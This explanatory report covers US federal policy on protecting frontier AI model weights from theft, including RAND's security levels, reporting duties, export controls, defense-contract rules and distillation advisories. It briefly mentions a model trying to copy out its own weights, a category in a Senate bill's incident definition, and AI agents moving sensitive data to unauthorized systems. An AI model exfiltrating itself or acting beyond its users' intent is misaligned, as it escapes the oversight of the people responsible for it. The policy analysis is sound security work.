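# US federal policy on securing frontier AI model weights from theft

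## What model weights are and what protecting them involves

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model outputs for a given input. A company that has spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training stores the resulting weights in computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Since 2023 the US government has tried to keep foreign states and others from copying the weights of frontier models, the general-purpose models that perform near the best of their time. Some of its policies require companies to report how they protect their weights or to have particular protections. Others offer help, such as intelligence about attackers or security testing, which a company may accept or decline.

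### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

The size of a model in storage is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Most leading developers keep their parameter counts secret, so take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, a common format:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A single portable drive can hold that much, and a model five times larger would fit on a few. These sizes are realistic. The nonprofit research organization RAND put frontier models in the terabyte range in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described its own weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. RAND also cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

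Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, along with the work of gathering data and developing training methods. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

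The owner also can't control how a stolen copy is used. Companies usually sell access to a model through their own servers, where they can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. They can't do this when a copy runs on someone else's machines. Companies also train models to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove much of this behavior with further training.

The owner of stolen model weights cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral. Stolen access to a model is easier to end. When contractors misused a key to Anthropic's models, the company cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

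### The government's definitions

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since revoked, narrowly defined a model weight as any number inside an AI model that "helps determine the model's outputs" for a given input. The definition mattered in practice because the order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report who held the weights of certain powerful models and how they protected them.

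A year later, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) introduced a broader term, "critical technical artifacts", for information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that in the hands of anyone but the developer "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities". Weights qualify, and in some cases so do the associated training data and code. The definition can also cover future kinds of AI, which Biden noted might rely on different artifacts. A policy that protects critical technical artifacts therefore covers more than one that protects only weights, but is harder to apply because someone has to judge which code or data would substantially lower an outsider's costs.

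### Three cases: a copied file, a million queries, a published model

Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies the weights to a drive and takes them to a competitor, which then has the exact model. This is weight theft even if the engineer worked with the weights every day, because the company's permission to use them did not include permission to remove them.

If the same engineer leaves with no files but remembers how the company trained the model, the competitor must still pay to train its own, but it can apply the methods to every model it builds afterwards. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judged this kind of know-how harder to secure than weights, which a company can gather on a few guarded servers. Training methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak in a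 conversation. They are also valuable. For language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

In distillation, a rival sends a model millions of queries and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting imitation has some of the original's abilities, but the rival needs a model and computing power of its own to make it. Limits on queries and checks on customers can stop distillation, but encrypting the weights or guarding the data center can't, because the weights never leave the owner's servers. American and Chinese companies are in dispute over the practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese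 labs accused of copying its models. RAND included distillation in its 2024 list of attacks because it considered mimicry of a model together with copying, but a company can be strong against one and weak against the other.

Distillation also requires a model that outsiders can query. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff use heavily for coding and other internal work and that it has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A foreign lab that wanted such a model would have to break into Anthropic's systems or recruit an insider. As companies withhold more of their best models, weight theft becomes a bigger problem relative to distillation.

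The last case is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download. Downloading it is lawful, and RAND left such models out of its framework because securing one copy is pointless when everyone can get another. Whether the government should restrict publication is a separate debate. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, covers the arguments for restricting, monitoring or promoting it. The Meta leak is a borderline case. Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers, and somebody then put them online for everyone, so the copying was unauthorized although nobody had to break in.

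Open-weight models also reduce the value of theft, since a thief gains only what a free download does not already provide. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a long simulated cyberattack. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. On this evidence, a stolen frontier model would put an attacker several months or more ahead of what anyone can download. That is a large advantage for an intelligence service or a rival lab, but it shrinks as new open-weight models come out.

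### RAND's attackers and security levels

People who discuss how well companies protect their weights mostly use terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 kinds of attack in nine groups, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, tampering with a supplier's products, getting into a building, and bribing or blackmailing an employee. The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, labeled OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). RAND then defined a security level to match each class.

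| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider-threat program |
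| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, protections equivalent to those for top-secret intelligence |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It also warned that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent network security may still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

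Model weights are easier to guard than a training method because the files are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the network slows their theft. Copying out the two-terabyte model above would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic uses such limits. They would do little against someone who can carry out a drive, so a company also has to control physical access and the staff who can reach the weights.

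RAND was much less confident about the top of its scale. It said that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, but that a system at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and thought that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered its lists of protections as a guide for security teams and said that they were not a compliance standard. A lawmaker who wanted to require SL4 would have to settle many questions that the experts left open.

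### What companies have reached, and what they aim for

Public evidence on weight security consists of companies' own statements and outsiders' estimates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finds that commitments to secure weights are common. But Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found the industry's approaches inconsistent and saw competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that voluntary commitments are enough.

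Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections the company introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4. "AI Safety Level 3" is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said these protections should stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state attackers with advanced tools and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 has no exception for insiders, so Anthropic's account suggests protection somewhat short of a full SL3. Anthropic revised the section on weight security in its next risk report, in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's close reading, attributes much of the change throughout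 that document to AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that the industry as a whole was at a similar level, with most frontier labs finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The talk is undated but came after RAND's report, and the speaker stressed that the companies do not publish this information, so the guess is weak evidence for late 2026.

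AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, read the companies' published policies as planning for only SL3 or SL4, even for much more powerful models. Anthropic changed its policy in 2026. The new version recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, even the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some of the company's commitments, including one to a RAND security level, now depend on competitors doing the same, because a company that took these measures alone might fall behind less careful rivals. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on companies' safety claims, similarly argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, although only that level would give real assurance.

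SL5 is still years away. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) targets 2028 or 2029 and begins with buildings, hardware and staffing, because these need planning years ahead. In the meantime, the most capable states can mount operations that no leading company publicly claims it can stop.

Several federal bodies have a role in closing that gap. The Commerce Department works with AI developers through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an AI Security Center to help protect AI systems from foreign threats. The Department of Homeland Security advises companies on cyber defense, and the intelligence agencies track foreign attempts at theft. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, oversees the NSA and can set security terms in its contracts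 with AI companies.

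## What companies must report and what security they must have

The first federal policy on weight security was a set of promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made to the Biden White House in July 2023. They promised to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Fifteen companies had made the commitments by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

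The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best models available in mid-2023. Each company decided for itself what counted as secure, and there were no inspections or penalties. A company that broke its promise might never have to admit it, since outsiders couldn't see how it stored its weights.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required some companies to disclose information to the government. Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry and collect information from it for national defense. The section's stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

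The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the duty on any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating powerful cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Including these models was the right choice for addressing weight theft, because a thief can remove many of the safeguards.

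These companies had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process from tampering by sophisticated attackers;
- who owned the weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- how the models performed in safety tests that simulate misuse or attack, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

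Under a separate clause, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they built models.

A developer may own a model whose weights are also stored on a cloud provider's servers, and a thief needs to steal only one copy. A company that reported both the weights it owned and the weights it possessed would have shown the government each place that needed guarding.

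The order required companies to describe "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken" but set no minimum level of security. A company that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server would have complied by reporting this accurately. The government could then have warned the company or offered help, but section 4.2 gave it no power to require better security.

### Which models the threshold covered

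Whether a model is dangerous enough to count as dual-use is a matter of judgment, so the order told Commerce to set technical conditions that a company could check, and to update them regularly. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in one data center joined by fast networking. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

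A common approximation shows which models fell on each side:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 arises because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take the trillion-parameter model from the previous section and train it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 operations

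This is below the threshold, so the model is exempt. With 20 trillion tokens it is covered:

6 × 10^12 × 20 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The dividing line is about 16.7 trillion tokens. The weights take up two terabytes on either side of it, so they are equally easy to carry away, and the models would probably have similar abilities.

Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold, even though a thief would get all trillion parameters.

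The threshold would have missed many of the most important models of 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The interim rule would not have required Anthropic to report how it protected the weights of any model below the threshold, however capable.

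Better training methods help explain this. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check, but it goes out of date quickly as those methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the eight-month halving estimate mentioned earlier. If that pace had continued, the performance that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026. Commerce could have lowered the threshold to keep up, but that would also have brought in more companies whose models were nowhere near the frontier.

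### What happened to the reports

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report. There appears to be no public record of which companies filed or what they wrote about their weights. Secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reports led anyone to improve security.

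In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent them questions, including some about how they protected their weights. It had not issued a final rule when the administration changed.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended Commerce's instruction to collect the reports and left the proposed rule with no order to carry out. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the Act to restore the reporting duty if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

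When the order ended, the government lost information about weight security, but companies' security obligations did not change because the order had never required any protections.

### Export controls on weights

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which mostly concerned exports of advanced chips but also placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control. A company would have needed a license to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more to most of the world, with easier terms for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. Open-weight models were exempt. Data centers abroad would have had to meet physical and cybersecurity standards to hold controlled weights under the easier terms.

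Unlike section 4.2, this was a security requirement, but its scope was narrow. An export control applies when a company sends something abroad or shares it with a foreign person. A developer that kept its weights in a poorly guarded building in California and did not share them with a foreign person would not have needed a license. The conditions would have protected copies in other countries from theft but would not have changed the security of the original.

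The AI Diffusion rule, including these conditions, "has never been enforced", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but left the regulations formally in place for another 18 months, including a license requirement it did not intend to enforce. Their removal took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new restrictions in the department's summary concern chips and the data centers that rent them out, including to Chinese companies, and none of them replaces the control on weights.

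The government has used export law to control individual models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce sent Anthropic a letter on June 12, 2026, requiring a license for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered sharing them with any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called the requirement unprecedented because it applied to access to the models as well as the models themselves. By the end of June, Commerce had authorized release of the models to specific trusted partners.

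Such a letter can make theft harder by reducing the number of people allowed to handle the weights. But citizenship is a poor predictor of who will steal, and a license requirement does not by itself isolate a server or slow the copying of a large file. The letter also binds only the company that receives it, not rivals with equally capable models.

### Security as a condition of defense contracts

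Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The department must then make contractors follow the framework, by amending its purchasing rules or by similar means (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

The section binds companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department under a contract or other agreement. It covers the AI systems that the department acquires and their components, including model weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms". It therefore also covers the training methods that RAND considered harder to secure.

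The framework must address several risks besides theft, including counterfeit parts and poisoned training data in the supply chain, deliberate tampering, accidental exposure, and insiders. Congress mentioned the Defense Department's workforce in the wording on insiders, although the people best placed to copy a frontier model's weights work for the company that made it. The department could still cover company employees, since the framework must address "all relevant aspects" of security, but Congress did not say so explicitly.

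Unlike the 2023 order, section 1513 gives some indication of how much security is enough. Protections must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the system. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. Its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. A standard of that kind is aimed at foreign intelligence services, the attackers RAND had in mind for SL4 and SL5, though the act does not use RAND's levels.

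Congress also required the department to weigh the security benefits of the rules against how much they would slow AI development, and to tailor them narrowly to each contractor's work. An AI company could argue that isolating its weights on a separate network would delay new models, and the department would have to consider that argument.

How much the framework protects will depend on which copies of a model it covers. If a company sells the department a model and also runs it for commercial customers, strict rules that apply only to the copy on the department's servers won't stop a spy from stealing the commercial copy. The act's definition covers the weights of a system that the department has acquired, which suggests that a copy's location shouldn't matter. But the instruction to tailor the rules narrowly could support a more limited reading. Models that a company keeps for its own staff,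 such as the "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, fall outside the definition unless the department acquires them.

The framework may be years away. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing it. The only date set was June 16, 2026, by which the department had to update Congress on its progress. The act doesn't require the department to publish that update, so outsiders may not know how far the work has got.

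The law firm compares the new framework with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's general security program for contractors, which the framework is supposed to extend. That program began with the defense act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in the autumn of 2025. If the AI framework took as long, it would reach contractors around the end of 2031, although the department can now build on an existing program.

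Crowell also expects the framework to influence security standards well beyond defense work. This is plausible for companies that want military business, since running two security systems for the same model would be awkward. But a company that finds the terms too strict can decline the contract, and section 1513 then won't apply to it.

Two other provisions of the act address AI security but don't place the same demands on contractors. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI used within the department, and section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

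### A bill to make contractors report thefts

A company that discovers a theft of its weights may prefer not to disclose it. Section 5 of a pending bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require any company that provides a frontier model to the Defense Department to report security incidents. The bill deals mostly with how the military uses AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it as S. 4656 in June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

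The bill's definition of an incident includes theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, failed attempts at either, serious weaknesses that could allow a theft, and cases in which a model tries to copy out its own weights. A company would have 72 hours from discovery to send an initial report. The report would have to describe how the attacker got in, if known, and whether the attacker had taken or altered weights, training data or source code. The department would pass the report to the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify the armed services committees of Congress within seven days.

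The duty would apply to models that the contractor has developed, trained or hosted, as well as those it provides to the department. A company with a defense contract would therefore have to report the theft of a model that it had never sold to anyone. The bill is broader than section 1513 in this respect, but like that section it leaves out companies that do no business with the department.

Under the bill, a serious weakness that exposes weights counts as a weight-security incident, with a deadline of 72 hours. But the bill also lists "a material vulnerability" that could permit extraction of a model as another kind of incident, with a deadline of seven days. A security team that found such a flaw could not tell from the bill which deadline applied. The department would have to settle this in the guidance it must issue within 90 days of enactment.

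Like the 2023 order, S. 4656 would create a reporting duty without requiring any particular protection. The reports would arrive at different times, however. Under the order, the government could have learned of a weak defense before anyone exploited it. Under the bill, companies would report a known weakness, an attempted theft or a completed theft. These reports could help the government warn other companies that the same attacker might target, but a report of a completed theft would come too late to protect the stolen weights.

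### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main agreement with the AI companies is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and later White House statements list xAI as SpaceX. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it to reporters as morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

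Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law.

In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

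webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the Accord in detail but mentions no commitment to protect weights from theft. The Accord includes cybersecurity among the areas in which a company should monitor what its models can do. The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems or accessing them in unintended ways. The December statement has the same focus on model capabilities and behavior, judging by the passages quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

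These controls could help if a model tried to copy out its own weights, but they would do little against a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the company or an employee who walks out with a drive. A company could ask its auditor to examine how it stores its weights, but the published commitments don't require this. The July 2023 commitments were more specific about protecting weights, with promises about access, insiders and storage. All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI had made those promises.

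## How the government helps companies protect their weights

Presidents of both parties have also offered AI companies help, mostly from defense and intelligence agencies, in preventing theft. President Biden's national security memorandum NSM-25 set out a general policy of assistance in October 2024. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended more cooperation. Congress then ordered the NSA to write security guidance in the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). In June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under all four policies, companies may decline the help.

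| Text | Who must act | Deadline | Help for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | National Security Council staff, the intelligence agencies and five departments | 90 and 180 days for two reviews, none for assistance | "Appropriate" assistance "as necessary" |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Defense Department, with Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies | None | Cooperation against hackers and insiders |
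| Section 6601, December 2025 | NSA | None | Written guidance against theft by foreign states |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence, NSA | October 3, 2026 | Partnerships that may include six kinds of help |

### The October 2024 memorandum

Section 3.2 of NSM-25 says that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American advances in AI. In it, Biden made it government policy to protect the AI work of companies, universities and civil society from foreign intelligence services, and to help those groups where necessary. The section doesn't say which agency should provide the help or what form it should take. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported that agencies were to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information, which is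 more specific than anything in section 3.2.

The section's detailed orders were about the government's own knowledge of threats. National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the priorities that guide intelligence collection and recommend changes that would make foreign threats to the AI industry easier to spot. An intelligence agency is more likely to warn companies about an operation if it is looking for one. Within 180 days, the Director's office and five departments had to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. A cloud provider that stores several developers' weights would be an obvious candidate for a critical node.

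The 90-day deadline passed on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the 180-day deadline passed in April, so completing the work fell largely to an administration that had not ordered it. Intelligence priorities are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it finished the work. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day but left NSM-25 in force for more than 16 months afterward, even though Biden had written the memorandum to carry out an instruction in that order.

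Section 3.2 also covered foreign investment reviews, which a company can't simply decline. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines foreign purchases of and investments in American businesses, and the president can block a deal that threatens national security. Biden told the committee to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to training techniques, "critical technical artifacts" such as weights, or other proprietary insights. An investor can sometimes get technical information through a board seat or a joint project, without breaking into anything. The review doesn't protect against a spy who has no stake in the company.

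### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes one recommendation on protecting AI companies. It says the Defense Department should lead other agencies in working with top American developers to protect the companies' innovations from malicious cyber actors, insiders and other security risks. The plan sets no date and doesn't list services that the agencies should provide. It recommends cooperation and no new duties, as might be expected from a plan that praises Trump for revoking Executive Order 14110 and describes that order as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime".

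The plan is more demanding about the government's own use of AI. It calls for technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable states. These standards don't cover the commercial data centers where developers may keep their own copies of the weights. A company that wanted to reach SL5 could adopt some of the standards if the government shared them, but the plan wouldn't require it to. NSPM-11 continued the focus on government systems by ordering a plan for government computing, including new facilities with high security requirements.

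### NSA guidance against theft by foreign states

Under section 6601, Congress now requires the NSA director to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries", though companies don't have to follow it. The guidance must identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would most help a foreign state if it gained access to them. It must also propose ways to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. The NSA may work with willing companies and researchers and lend them computing resources.

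The idea came from a House bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919), which Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties introduced in June 2025. It would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook", report its progress to Congress after 90 days, and submit a final report, including a public version, after 270 days. Section 6601 has none of these deadlines. If Congress had kept them, the public version would have been due by September 14, 2026.

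Congress also dropped the most ambitious part of the bill, which would have required the NSA to say which levels of security, if any, could be reached only with substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. This work could have shown what government help companies would need to reach SL5. The sponsors added that the passage on levels of security did not authorize any regulation. Senator Mark Kelly's office, in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, describes a Senate version that asked only for "security guidance", and the wording of section 6601 is closer to that version.

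The NSA does not appear to have published anything identified as the section 6601 guidance. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* covers a March 2026 document on a related subject, the weaknesses that outside data, models and software can introduce into an organization's systems. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued advice on incidents in which AI agents do things their users did not intend, such as moving sensitive data to an unauthorized system. These incidents are a different problem from theft by a foreign state. The November entries in the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* are about access cards and encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

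The NSA may have acted even though no public document exists. Section 6601 allows it to issue the guidance in classified form and to choose who receives it, so it could comply by briefing a few companies in private. Smaller developers, and the cloud providers and suppliers that the NSA left out, would then not benefit.

### Help against distillation

The government has been much more open about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memorandum on April 23, 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In it, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American frontier models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

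The administration promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and look for ways to hold those behind the distillation campaigns accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that it also planned to encourage developers to share more information and to help them detect the campaigns. These measures set no new security requirements for the companies. A separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, covers sanctions, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it the day before. Despite its name, the bill targets the extraction of a model's abilities rather than the theft of its weights.

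Kratsios acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models made by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". This is an important difference from weight theft, since a copy of the weights has the original's full performance.

Five months later, the government published some of the intelligence it had promised companies. The NSA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described methods such as buying premium subscriptions in bulk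 for teams of developers to share and sending queries through gray-market intermediaries.

The agencies recommended three measures. Companies should look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. They should also share information with cloud providers and other model developers, because a campaign spread across several services may look harmless on any one of them.

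Some of the details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but both came out after mid-2025, months after R1. The error doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the lists of models. The advisory is still the clearest public example of the government telling AI companies who the attackers are, what methods they use and how to counter them. There appears to be no public equivalent for weight theft.

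### The partnerships in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is mostly about getting the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but section 4(c) is the most specific federal offer of help with weight security so far. In it, Trump gave the agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against distillation. The term "AI technologies" is broad enough to cover training methods as well as weights. The section lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include", so the agencies can choose among them.

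Of the help the government can give companies, threat intelligence is the hardest to get elsewhere. If the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service had found a flaw in a brand of network equipment, it could warn an AI company that uses the equipment, and the company could isolate it before the attack. But the NSA may hesitate to share a warning that would reveal how it got the information, and the company would need staff with security clearances to read it. Section 4(c) doesn't mention clearances for company staff.

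Trump's policy mentions government help with vetting employees. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it has little chance of discovering that a foreign intelligence service has recruited the person. Government vetting could therefore help companies guard against the "sophisticated insiders" that Anthropic excluded from its claims about its own security. Trump left the details to the agencies, including which employees they would vet, whether an employee could refuse, and how much the government would tell the employer.

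The offer of "joint AI red-team exercises" in section 4(c) is ambiguous, and the agencies could run either of two kinds. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break into a network as an attacker would. If NSA hackers did this at an AI company, they could test its defenses against methods that commercial testers may not know. In the AI industry, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model produce harmful output, which reveals little about how well the company guards the weights.

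Joint security research is for work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". It could include developing equipment that SL5 requires but that does not exist yet. Such research takes years, however, and Trump made the whole memorandum subject to available funding.

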